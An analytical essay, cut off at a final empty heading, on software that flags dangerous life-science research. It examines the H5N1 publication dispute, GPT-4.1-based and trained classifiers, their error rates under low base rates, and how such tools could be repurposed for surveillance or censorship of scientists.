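# Surveillance and censorship risks of software that flags dangerous research, and how to constrain them

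## Background: tools that flag dangerous research

Some biological research produces knowledge that a terrorist or a hostile state could use. Research classifiers are programs that look for such work by sorting papers, grant descriptions and preprints (manuscripts that scientists post online before peer review) into categories of danger. Funders, journals and preprint servers could use them to decide which texts a human expert should review. Governments or employers could use them to watch scientists or to keep legitimate work from being published. Some developers acknowledge these risks and have promised safeguards.

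### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Almost any result in the life sciences has a conceivable harmful use, so the phrase "dual use" singles out very little. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), this is why the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that the US government set up in 2005, coined the narrower term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). It means life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. The board counted harm to crops, animals and the environment as well as to people, but only from misuse that one can reasonably anticipate on current understanding. That limit is hard to apply because, as Gronvall (2017) pointed out in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, nobody can know how knowledge will be misused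 without unusual insight into the plans of those who would misuse it.

The usual example is a 2001 study in which researchers in Australia created a strain of mousepox virus that killed even mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone could use the paper as a guide to defeating a human vaccine.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. For example, scientists have given yeast the ability to turn sugar into opiates, which makes no pathogen more dangerous. This may still be dual-use research, and the developers of *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a Dutch self-assessment tool for scientists, list it as such because it could make homemade heroin possible. In news reports and policy, "gain-of-function" usually refers more narrowly to changing a pathogen so that it spreads more easily,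 causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Virologists do such work to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, blames the gap between the two meanings for a decade of complications in US policy and public debate. The gap also matters for software, because a classifier set to find gain-of-function research in the broad sense will flag a good deal of ordinary genetics.

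### Why anyone wants to find such work

In the weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the news media. Journals that published microbiology came under pressure to explain how they would handle papers that could help another attacker. Editors, scientists and officials met in Washington in January 2003 to work out an answer, and the next month they issued it as the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the director of the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom.

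They agreed that an editor may occasionally find that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit, and that the authors should then modify the paper or the journal should decline it. Nearly all also held that some information is too risky to publish, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". A research classifier is an attempt to write such lists or definitions. Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some observers saw the statement as a move to head off heavy-handed government regulation. The statement left each editor to decide case by case, and fourteen years later the National Academies still found no agreed guidelines for when to change or withhold a paper.

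The best-known dispute began in late 2011. H5N1 avian influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each reported mutations that let the virus travel through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model human flu transmission. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice.

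In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* attributes this decision mainly to fear of deliberate misuse. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In January the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they ended only after a year.

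The board then reversed itself, after the researchers had presented unpublished data to a World Health Organization meeting in February and revised their manuscripts. On March 29 and 30, 2012, the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) give both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne between ferrets, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. The minority thought Fouchier's data showed that the altered virus spread through the air and seemed as pathogenic as its parent. They doubted that health officials could make much use of the mutations soon.

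These 18 people had the full manuscripts, discussions with the researchers and access to security information, which is far more than a classifier has when it reads only an abstract. A third of them still disagreed with the rest about what one paper would enable a reader to do.

Both H5N1 papers eventually appeared. Journals also published the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus and the synthesis of horsepox virus after similar arguments, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*. One reason is that research is hard to stop once the manuscript is finished, because the researchers have already done the experiment and colleagues have often heard about it at conferences. The NSABB itself urged identifying such concerns early in the research, which means reviewing proposals and ongoing work as well as papers.

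### Who screens today

Several groups already look for dangerous research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists who apply for federal money to state in writing whether their project involves dangerous gain-of-function work. Their institutions must certify the application, and the funding agency must check it.

Journals' practices are less consistent. Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 life-science journals, and of the 155 that replied, only 7.7 percent (about a dozen) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. *One Study, Two Paths* describes an editor who had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term. The survey dates from 2012 or earlier, but only a minority of journals had written policies even when *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*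 appeared in 2021.

Preprint servers have the least time to screen manuscripts. At the biology server bioRxiv, staff check each manuscript for completeness and scope, and software compares its text with earlier publications. Volunteer scientists then consider whether the manuscript is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. bioRxiv (2022) said that the whole process usually takes 24 to 48 hours and that about 5 percent of submissions fail, across all reasons. Its medical counterpart, medRxiv, expressly screens for dual-use research of concern.

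The two servers together receive roughly 7,000 submissions a month (*Nature*, quoted in Price 2025, *AI Content Is Tainting Preprints*), or about 230 a day. Screeners also have to watch for manuscripts that a language model may have written, and they turn away more than ten formulaic ones a day. This workload gives a server reason to consider software that picks out the few manuscripts that most need an expert.

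Publishers already use software to flag other problems in manuscripts. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* reports that the American Society for Microbiology ran an image checker on 2,627 accepted manuscripts in a year and found concerns in 410. In the first trial, on a single journal, authors resolved most of the queries by correcting a figure or adding a credit. The H5N1 dispute suggests that danger is much harder to confirm than a duplicated image, which an editor can confirm by looking at it.

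### Three kinds of research classifier

Every research classifier needs a criterion, meaning the written rule, word list or set of labelled examples that determines what it looks for. The classifier flags any text that meets the criterion, so a flag shows only that the text met it, not that the research is dangerous. People can forget this once a flag has consequences. For instance, two Oxford researchers have suggested that if one preprint server flags an article as potentially concerning, the others could refuse to post it until it has passed peer review (*Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science*, Laboratory Equipment).

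The simplest method is keyword matching, in which software selects every text that contains a term from a list. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used such a list as the first stage in screening bioRxiv preprints. The terms came from the 2024 US oversight policy and from the export-control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. They include Ebola virus, ricin and sarin. They also include "Influenza A virus", which matches an abstract about a seasonal flu vaccine if it uses those words, but not an abstract that says only "H5N1". Keyword matching takes little computing power and anyone can see why a text matched, but it cannot distinguish an experiment on anthrax from a history of anthrax. Lists also go out of date; the US government replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026, two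 months after *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* came out as a preprint.

A trained model learns from labelled papers instead of following a written rule. Its builders collect examples of what they do and don't want to find, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the labels. The model can then score papers that nobody has labelled. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, built one to find the products of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research articles. They trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles, along with genuine ones, and ran it on cancer research from 1999 to 2024. Nobody could assemble a comparable set of officially reviewed dangerous papers, because the NSABB examined only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. Builders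 would have to ask experts to label many more, and the model would learn those experts' judgments, including the contested ones. It would also be hard to explain why the model flagged a particular paper.

A language model needs neither a word list nor a training set of labelled papers, because its users describe in ordinary sentences what it should look for. In their second stage, Sharma and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, to act as a biosecurity expert and score each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine concern DURC, three concern pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five concern practical detail such as production methods. The instructions distinguish direct evidence, such as a reported mutant that resists a flu drug, from contextual evidence, such as the use of ferrets in a transmission experiment, which implies airborne testing. The team scored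 every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged it if its average score on any criterion reached 3. They flagged 232 of 1,000 papers. A score of 3 requires only clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence, so a paper can be flagged even if its abstract reports no dangerous result. This method handles paraphrase far better than a word list does, and anyone who rewrites the instructions changes what the tool finds.

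### The builders' own warning

Sharma and colleagues do not describe their tool as harmless. In the impact statement at the end of the paper, they acknowledge that such tools "could be misused for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research". They offer four safeguards:

- The tools focus on published studies and do not track individual scientists.
- They classify content and do not censor it.
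- The methodology is transparent and the algorithms are open source.
- Several groups with a stake in the matter share in governing the tools ("multi-stakeholder governance").

The whole commitment is two sentences long. The team has acted on part of it by releasing its instructions, scoring rules and annotated data, but it does not name a body that would do the governing or explain what would make other users of the code follow the same terms.

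Some of the paper's own proposals are also hard to reconcile with the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues suggest that journals could leave abstracts open but restrict detailed methods to authenticated researchers, a step beyond classifying papers. They also suggest that biosafety committees, which review laboratory work at research institutions, could use lightweight screening tools to decide which submissions need expert attention first. Those submissions come from identifiable scientists and describe unpublished work, so screening them does not fit the promise to screen only published studies, although the team's own screening of bioRxiv does.

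## What a flag means and how often it is wrong

A flag shows only that a text met a criterion, but a funder or an editor might take it to mean any of the following:

- The text mentions a listed topic, such as Ebola virus.
- The work meets a policy definition, such as the definition of DURC.
- The work is dangerous, in the sense that doing or publishing it makes serious harm more likely.
- The author did something wrong.

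These claims need very different evidence. A word search can show that a text mentions Ebola virus. Deciding whether work meets a policy definition requires knowledge of both the policy and the biology, and usually more information than the abstract gives. How dangerous the work is also depends on who could use the result and what else they would need. Whether the author did something wrong depends on what the author knew and which rules applied, and an abstract rarely covers either.

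Sharma and colleagues discuss a flagged study of how BANAL-236, a bat virus related to the one that causes COVID-19, enters and multiplies in bat and human cells. The study averaged above 3 for altered host range, altered tissue tropism (a change in which tissues a virus infects) and pandemic potential. Sharma and colleagues call its aim a legitimate public health goal and say the flag does not indicate negligence by the researchers. An administrator who sees only a scientist's name beside the words "pandemic potential" will not have that explanation.

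Work can even meet a policy definition because the scientists were being careful. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of studying tuberculosis. The bacterium that causes it requires a high-containment laboratory and takes about three weeks to form a visible colony, so researchers move single tuberculosis genes into a harmless relative that forms colonies in three days. In many of these experiments the harmless bacterium gains a trait, such as longer survival inside the immune cells that normally destroy it. This technically enhances the harmful consequences of a microbe, one of the seven outcomes that define DURC in the 2012 US policy. Godbold and colleagues put "dangerous" in quotation marks when discussing this work.

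### Whether a text can be dangerous

Some scholars doubt that either people or software could identify danger by reading a paper. Sam Weiss Evans argues in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022) that all research is dual use, and that whether it becomes a threat depends on the social setting in which people make and use it. His main example is a US pharmaceutical company whose researchers built models to predict which candidate drugs would be toxic, so that chemists could avoid them. After an invitation to speak at a security conference, the researchers reversed the search to favor toxicity. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had worked on such models for years and wrote that they had never thought of this possibility. A classifier built around a list of pathogens would have been unlikely to flag a paper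 on those models.

Evans (2017) argues in *The Construction of New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences* that it is usually unclear how much concern a piece of knowledge deserves, and that communities are better placed than individuals to judge this. Evans also objects to marking off a small category of worrying research, because it encourages people to think that everything outside the category is harmless. People could likewise assume that papers a classifier leaves unflagged are harmless.

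One reply is that a term covering all research doesn't help anyone choose what to review. *Google "Toaster Laser"*, a reader's response to a later essay on dual use, makes this point by observing that even a toaster can have a military application. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, starts from the same premise as Evans but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that because people could use most information to cause harm, reviewers should concentrate on the most worrying part. The framework rates both the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales.

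In some cases, a paper's content also matters regardless of context. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* attributes the H5N1 controversy to the reported finding that the virus needed only a few changes to its proteins to spread between mammals. People worried that anyone with basic laboratory skills could use that information.

The reply refutes the strongest version of Evans's claim. Some texts do more than others to help a reader cause harm, and reviewers can often tell a mutation list from a survey of bird migration. But how much a text helps depends on what its readers already know and have, which changes over time and does not appear in the abstract. In RAND's terms, a classifier can detect some signs of impact but very few of probability. Evans also grants that lists of known threats keep a "very limited, though still essential, utility". A flag can therefore be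 a good reason to review a paper, but it cannot establish whether the paper is dangerous.

### How Sharma and colleagues reached 232 flags

Sharma and colleagues began with the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. They used a keyword list to narrow these to 2,361, or 4.5 percent, and had GPT-4.1 score the most recent 1,000 three times each. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 out of 5 on any of the 17 criteria.

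Many more papers are flagged because meeting any one criterion is enough. No single DURC criterion flagged more than 3.5 percent of the papers, but the nine together flagged 11.4 percent (114 papers). The three criteria for pandemic pathogens flagged 142 papers, and the five for practical detail flagged 53. These groups overlap, and 13 papers appear in all three. More than half of the flagged papers (118 of 232) scored below 3 on every DURC criterion.

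Some of the criteria are also much broader than the policies behind them. One requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people, so a study of an H5N1 vaccine would qualify. The 2024 US policy was narrower, since it covered work that enhanced such a pathogen, recreated an extinct one or turned a milder microbe into one. A paper can therefore be flagged for its topic alone, because a high score on one criterion is enough.

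The instructions also include a worked scoring example for GPT-4.1, based on a study that compared how H5N1 viruses from a human, a cow and a mountain lion spread between hamsters. The example scores the study 4 for altered host range because it compares viruses from different hosts, and 3 for enhancement because differences in transmission imply "adaptation potential". The study's title describes a comparison of existing strains and mentions no alteration to any of them. A model that follows this example closely will flag many comparative virology studies.

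#### The control sets

To test the scoring, Sharma and colleagues used two sets of papers that should score close to zero: 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the keyword list had rejected, and 500 random preprints from arXiv, a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. The average score across all 17 criteria was 0.020 for the rejected bioRxiv papers and 0.001 for the arXiv papers, compared with 1.162 for the keyword-selected papers with GPT-4.1. All three averages were well below the 2.5 that random scoring would give.

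This is reassuring about gross errors, since the method does not flag papers on astronomy or plant growth as dangerous, but these were easy cases. A more useful test would have used papers that mention listed pathogens but that experts consider harmless, such as vaccine trials or histories of anthrax, because a classifier is likely to get these wrong. The rejected bioRxiv papers are also of little use for estimating how many dangerous papers the keyword list misses. If one preprint in a thousand were dangerous, a random sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none.

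#### Agreement between runs

The three scores for each paper let Sharma and colleagues measure how far GPT-4.1 agreed with itself when only the order of the criteria changed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement between raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 before they rely on a set of ratings, and at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

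GPT-4.1 did not reach 0.80 on any of the 17 criteria, and it reached 0.67 on eight, if 0.668 is rounded up. Its lowest values were for details of synthesis routes (0.33) and weaponization (0.40), two of the five practical-detail criteria that the team wrote for this study and that nobody has validated elsewhere. The team ran the same test on GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The summary row of the results table lists ten criteria at 0.67 or above for that model, but only five of the values in the table are that high. The fourth DURC criterion is "Enhanced Transmissibility" in the table but "Altered Host Range" in the definitions, and there are several other mismatches, so it is hard to be sure which value belongs to which criterion.

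Small disagreements can change the outcome for a paper near the threshold. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 on a criterion produce a flag, but changing one of them to a 2 removes it. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model is consistent, because a model that gave every coronavirus paper a 5 regardless of its content would also have a high alpha.

#### Two models, two answers

The largest warning sign is that the two models scored the same papers very differently. Using the same criteria on the same 1,000 papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.162 and GPT-OSS gave 0.19, about a sixth as much. Sharma and colleagues present both averages as evidence that the method separates relevant papers from irrelevant ones, since both exceed the controls. But all 232 flags come from GPT-4.1, and because the threshold for a flag is a fixed score of 3, GPT-OSS would probably flag far fewer papers. The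 higher average is also somewhat doubtful. A supplementary chart shows that most of GPT-4.1's scores were zero and that few papers reached even 1 on a given criterion, which is hard to reconcile with an average above 1.

Experts could settle which model is closer to the truth by reading a sample of the papers, but they have not done so on a large scale. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their scores as "algorithmic consensus, not definitive risk judgments". Without expert labels, nobody knows how many of the 232 flagged papers meet a policy definition, how many of the other 768 do, or whether a paper that scores 5 is more worrying than one that scores 3. The 23.2 percent figure is the share of papers scored 3 or more by GPT-4.1 after a keyword list had already selected them, so it does not measure how much dangerous research is on bioRxiv.

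### What 90 percent meant at Sandia

An older classifier did learn from expert labels. Caswell, Ting and colleagues built it at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government security laboratory, to help journals pick out papers for expert review, and described it in *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications* (2019). The University of Illinois supplied 272 abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, each with an expert's judgment. The team merged the labels "DURC" and "potential DURC", so the classifier learned to find papers of at least potential concern.

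The method was much simpler than a language model. The team turned each abstract into a list of word weights, with high weights for words frequent in that abstract but rare in the others. They then trained several standard programs to separate the two categories. For testing, the team divided the abstracts into five parts, trained the programs on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

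The 90 percent accuracy that Caswell and colleagues report is the detection rate, meaning the share of papers of concern that the programs found, not the share of all papers they classified correctly. To reach that rate, the team accepted many false positives, or flags on papers that the expert had judged harmless, because they thought it worse for a journal to miss a paper of concern than to read a harmless one unnecessarily. In one of the best results, a random forest, which takes a vote among many small decision trees, found 94 percent of the papers of concern and also flagged 28 percent of the others.

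They also tested how much the expert's own keywords mattered. The keyword list contained "toxin" and "virulence", but also "novel", "improve", "better" and "stable", which could appear in an abstract about almost anything. They found that the other words in the abstracts were critical to the programs' performance. This counts against keyword matching, but it also means the programs relied on patterns no expert had identified as signs of danger.

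Caswell and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and that the results might not hold for larger and more varied ones. If one paper in a thousand were of concern, 272 papers chosen at random would probably include none, so their set must also have contained a far higher share of such papers than the ordinary literature does. That share greatly affects how many flags are correct, as the calculation below shows.

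### Why two counts of dangerous papers differ

Godbold and colleagues collected every PubMed paper with "gain of function" in its title or abstract, which came to 20,099 after they removed duplicates and very short abstracts. Software then used word lists to set aside about 14,750 that concerned human genetics, such as mutations in cancer, and mentioned no microbe. People reviewed the titles of the remaining 5,346, and read the abstract if the title looked relevant.

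Accounts of the result give two different numbers for the dangerous remainder. The paper's abstract says that 145 papers "appeared to be" dangerous gain-of-function research, while *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a blog post by a longtime collaborator of several of the authors, opens with 15. Both numbers are in the paper, and they count different things:

| Group | Papers |
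|---|---|
| Appeared to concern dangerous gain-of-function research | 145 |
| of which reviews, commentaries and policy papers | 59 |
| of which experiments on drug resistance | 47 |
| of which other experiments | 39 |
| Other experiments judged to meet at least one DURC criterion | 15 |

The 145 therefore include 59 papers that report no experiment. A policy article arguing for tighter controls on dangerous research would be among them. The 15 are experiments that, in the team's judgment, gave a microbe or toxin one of the seven harmful properties in the 2012 policy. The 145 are 0.7 percent of all 20,099 papers, and the 15 are 0.07 percent.

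Even the smaller number depends on debatable choices. Godbold and colleagues left out all 47 drug-resistance experiments, mainly because nearly all of them studied resistance in the organism where it had arisen. But they describe five as exceptions, including one that made the yeast *Candida albicans* resistant to a common class of antifungal drugs and tested it in mice. Conferring resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so a stricter reader could add that paper to the 15. Current policy also requires a risk of significant consequences for society, and none of the bacteria or viruses in the 15 papers is on the US list of especially dangerous agents, so a more lenient reader could remove some of them.

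The search term "gain of function" was a poor guide to danger, producing both false positives and false negatives. Godbold and colleagues also found 62 papers in which researchers moved a gene into a different microbe, giving that microbe a function associated with disease. Most of the 62 met the DURC definition, but only 12 used "gain of function" in the title or abstract. A classifier that examined only papers selected this way would have missed the other 50.

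Expert readers did not fully agree either. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, considered 22 papers in which researchers had altered viruses, mostly by moving genes between them. They agreed that nine were dangerous gain-of-function research and six were not, but split on the other seven. True disagreement may be greater, because the most experienced specialist wrote an assessment first and the other two responded to it. The results also list one study, on a gene from orf, a virus of sheep and goats, twice, once with a unanimous vote and once with a split vote.

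One of the disagreements was over an experiment that put a monkeypox gene into vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccines. The researchers seem to have expected the new virus to suppress the immune system, but it did not. One specialist thought the expectation was enough to meet the definition, and the other two disagreed. Under US policy, the test is what researchers could reasonably anticipate before the work begins. Abstracts mostly describe what happened, so a classifier that reads them may lack the information needed to decide such a case. These disagreements also limit how accurate any classifier can be shown to be. If specialists disagree about a third of the difficult papers, there is no agreed answer for those papers to check the software against.

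### Calculating how many flags are correct

Suppose, all the same, that every paper either meets the criterion or does not. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of papers meeting the criterion that the classifier flags (the detection rate in the Sandia study). Specificity is the share of all other papers that it correctly leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all screened papers that truly meet the criterion. Then:

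precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line counts correct flags, and the bottom line counts all flags, correct and false.

If 0.1 percent of the 52,713 preprints that Sharma and colleagues collected were truly of concern, there would be about 53 such papers. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity would find about 47 of them. If its specificity were also 90 percent, it would wrongly flag a tenth of the other 52,660, or 5,266 papers. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, even though the classifier would be right about 90 percent of all the papers.

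Raising the specificity to 99 percent cuts the false flags to 527 and raises the precision to about 8 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to exceed 99.9 percent. The table adds two cases: one applies the Sandia error rates to the same preprints, and the other assumes that a keyword list first cuts the preprints to 2,361 without losing any of the 53.

| Classifier | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Flags to read per correct one |
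|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 47 | 5,266 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 47 | 527 | 8% | 12 |
| Random forest of Caswell and colleagues (94%, 72%) | 50 | 14,745 | 0.3% | 299 |
| Keyword list first, then 90% and 90% | 47 | 231 | 17% | 6 |

The last case shows why it helps to screen in two stages. The keyword list raises the base rate among the remaining papers from 0.1 to 2.2 percent, so a much larger share of a mediocre classifier's flags are correct. This assumes that the list drops no papers that should be flagged, which is optimistic given what Godbold and colleagues found about their own search term.

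Nobody knows the true base rate. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern (GOFROC)*, report only that such research is a very small fraction of all biology. Journals' own records suggest a figure below 0.1 percent. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that the Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, or 0.04 percent, and rejected none of them for it. The American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. These figures may be too low, because they count only what editors noticed, and Rappert's article is about why they noticed so little. But even at a base rate of 1 percent, ten times the assumed figure, the weaker classifier, with 90 percent sensitivity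 and specificity, would have a precision of only about 8 percent.

The same arithmetic roughly limits how many of GPT-4.1's flags could be correct. If it flagged all 2,361 keyword-selected papers at the rate it flagged the newest 1,000, it would produce about 548 flags. With a base rate of 0.1 percent, at most 53 of them, fewer than one in ten, could be correct. That would not be a defect if a flag meant only "worth a look", and Sharma and colleagues say they are not arguing that the flagged preprints are dangerous.

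### When a poor classifier is still useful

Medical researchers have used classifiers with low precision for years. Cochrane, an organization that reviews the evidence for medical treatments, has to find every randomized trial on a question among a very large number of other papers. According to *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, its classifier found 99 percent of the trials in a test set of 49,025 records, but only 8 percent of the records it selected were trials. Even with that low precision, reviewers would have had to read only about 20,000 of the records. *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier* (Moberg and Gornitzki, 2025) reports a detection rate of 99.6 percent on a separate set of 1,103 trials. It also reports the "number needed to read", the figure in the last column of the table above.

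A preprint server could use a danger classifier in the same way. With 99 percent specificity, the classifier in the example above would flag 574 papers over two years, or five or six a week, which a small group of experts could read. With 90 percent specificity, it would flag about 51 a week, and the experts would spend nearly all their time on harmless papers. Either workload is lighter than reading everything. For a server with no biosecurity expert on staff, even a crude ranking may be better than leaving the choice to whichever volunteer sees the manuscript.

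Cochrane's classifier was trained on 280,620 labelled records and tested on tens of thousands more, so its users know roughly how much it misses. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the method of Sharma and colleagues. To get one, experts would have to read thousands of unflagged papers, because dangerous ones are so rare. False flags are also harder to correct when the subject is danger. If Cochrane's classifier wrongly flags a paper as a randomized trial, a reader can spot the mistake within a minute or so, and it doesn't harm whoever wrote the paper. Danger takes longer to rule out, and a flag that leaks or stays on file could damage someone's reputation even after an expert has dismissed it.

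For these reasons such a tool should not decide anything alone. If a server automatically refused every preprint flagged by a classifier with 99 percent specificity, it would wrongly turn away 527 papers while stopping 47 dangerous ones. Automatically approving unflagged papers would also be unsafe, because the same classifier misses about five of the 53 dangerous papers, and a careful author could keep the worrying details out of the abstract. Averaging more runs or waiting for a more consistent model would not solve this, because a model that consistently applies too broad a criterion will still flag harmless papers.

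The errors would not fall evenly on scientists. A classifier built on lists of pathogens will rarely flag an ecologist, but it may flag the same virology laboratory several times a year. Much of that laboratory's work may be protective. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, examined papers on experiments that add or remove a function in pathogens and found that about 24 percent related to vaccine development. If an employer or funder counted flags per scientist, people who develop vaccines against dangerous viruses could have some of the highest counts.

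## How a danger classifier can be put to other uses

Repurposing a classifier means using it for a purpose other than the one that justified building it. For example, an employer could count the flags each scientist receives and use the counts to decide whom to promote. Better accuracy would not prevent this, because the employer could do it even if every flag were correct.

### What counts as repurposing

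Suppose a preprint server adopts a classifier to find manuscripts that describe how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Several different things could then go wrong:

- **Error.** The classifier flags a trial of a flu vaccine. The criterion does not cover vaccine trials, so an expert reader can correct the mistake.
- **A wider criterion under the same name.** The server's managers rewrite the criterion to cover any study of a listed pathogen, but they still call the flagged papers "dangerous research". Their purpose may be the same as before. Anyone who compares this year's flags with last year's will be misled.
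- **Repurposing.** A ministry obtains the flags and uses them to decide which scientists may travel to conferences. The criterion has not changed.
- **A tool for suppression.** The ministry builds its own classifier to find papers that contradict official statistics. It has repurposed nothing, because suppression was the aim from the start.

A classifier's criterion and purpose can also change together. If its managers began counting studies that question the government's account of an outbreak as "dangerous research", they would be changing both, and keeping the old name would hide the change.

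*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines dual use for language software in general as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended harms and tools whose main use is harmful. Requiring malice is too strict for research classifiers, because an administrator who ranks scientists by the flags on their work may believe that this protects the public.

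Critics of surveillance call the gradual repurposing of a system function creep. In *The Concept of Function Creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. A series of small extensions turns the system into something of a different kind. Koops argues that function creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change needs discussion. A minister who openly orders a preprint server to screen for disloyalty is repurposing its classifier, but this is not function creep. Function creep can easily happen when someone widens a criterion but keeps its old name.

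Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could use their flags to remove hazardous papers from the training text of scientific language models. This second use is not function creep, because they announce it in the same paper as the first and it serves the same purpose. It would become function creep if a developer quietly added research that was merely controversial to the list of papers to remove.

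Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that definitions like this treat repurposing as an exception, when such systems are normally repurposed. For example, a company that installs software to control entry to its premises can also use it to track attendance. Some repurposing is valuable. Researchers reused a program that scored patients' health risks to show that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white ones. If Kornweitz is right, a builder's statement of purpose is poor evidence of how others will use a tool. But a bias audit and a blacklist are both repurposing, so we need another criterion to distinguish them. Koops's test helps when the change is hidden, but a government can also announce a blacklist openly.

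### The argument in four premises

The argument that danger classifiers create a risk of surveillance and censorship runs as follows:

1. The criterion is a replaceable part of the classifier. In a language-model classifier, it is a few paragraphs of instructions.
2. Replacing it is cheap and takes little expertise.
3. Whoever runs the classifier can join its output to names, employers and funders.
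4. Some people who could run it have power over scientists and reasons to use it against them.

Therefore, building such tools and making their use normal raises the risk of surveillance and censorship.

### Which parts of the instructions concern biology

Sharma and colleagues print an abridged version of their instructions to GPT-4.1, so anyone can check the first premise against a real case.

| Part of the instructions | What it contains | What a different topic would require |
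|---|---|---|
| Role | Act as a biosecurity expert | A different job title |
| Task | Assess the title and abstract for evidence in each category | A different name for the concern |
| Types of evidence | Direct and contextual evidence, with examples from virology | Different examples |
| Scoring | A scale from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence) | No change |
| Output rules | Assess every category, give a line or two of evidence, return the paper's identifier | No change |
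| Categories | One-sentence definitions of the 17 criteria | Different definitions |
| Worked examples | Studies of H5N1 and drug-resistant anthrax | Different examples |

The definitions of all nine DURC criteria come to about a hundred words. Sharma and colleagues replaced them twice, once with instructions for pandemic pathogens and once with instructions for practical detail, and kept the same scoring scale and output rules. The keyword list that selects papers for scoring is just as easy to change, since it consists of names.

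Someone looking for critics of a government's vaccination policy could also keep the instruction to count contextual evidence as well as direct evidence. The model would then infer scientists' opinions from their choice of topic or data, and could flag people for views they had never expressed.

A classifier trained on labelled papers, such as the one from Sandia, has no such paragraphs to edit, so its users would have to collect new examples, label them and retrain it to look for something else. This is an obstacle, but a government that has censored for years already has files of banned texts that could serve as labelled examples. Language models can also do the labelling. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) cites a report by the Chinese state broadcaster that machines now do about 60 percent of data labelling. The first premise therefore holds for language-model classifiers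 and, with more work, for trained ones.

### How cheap it is to write a new criterion

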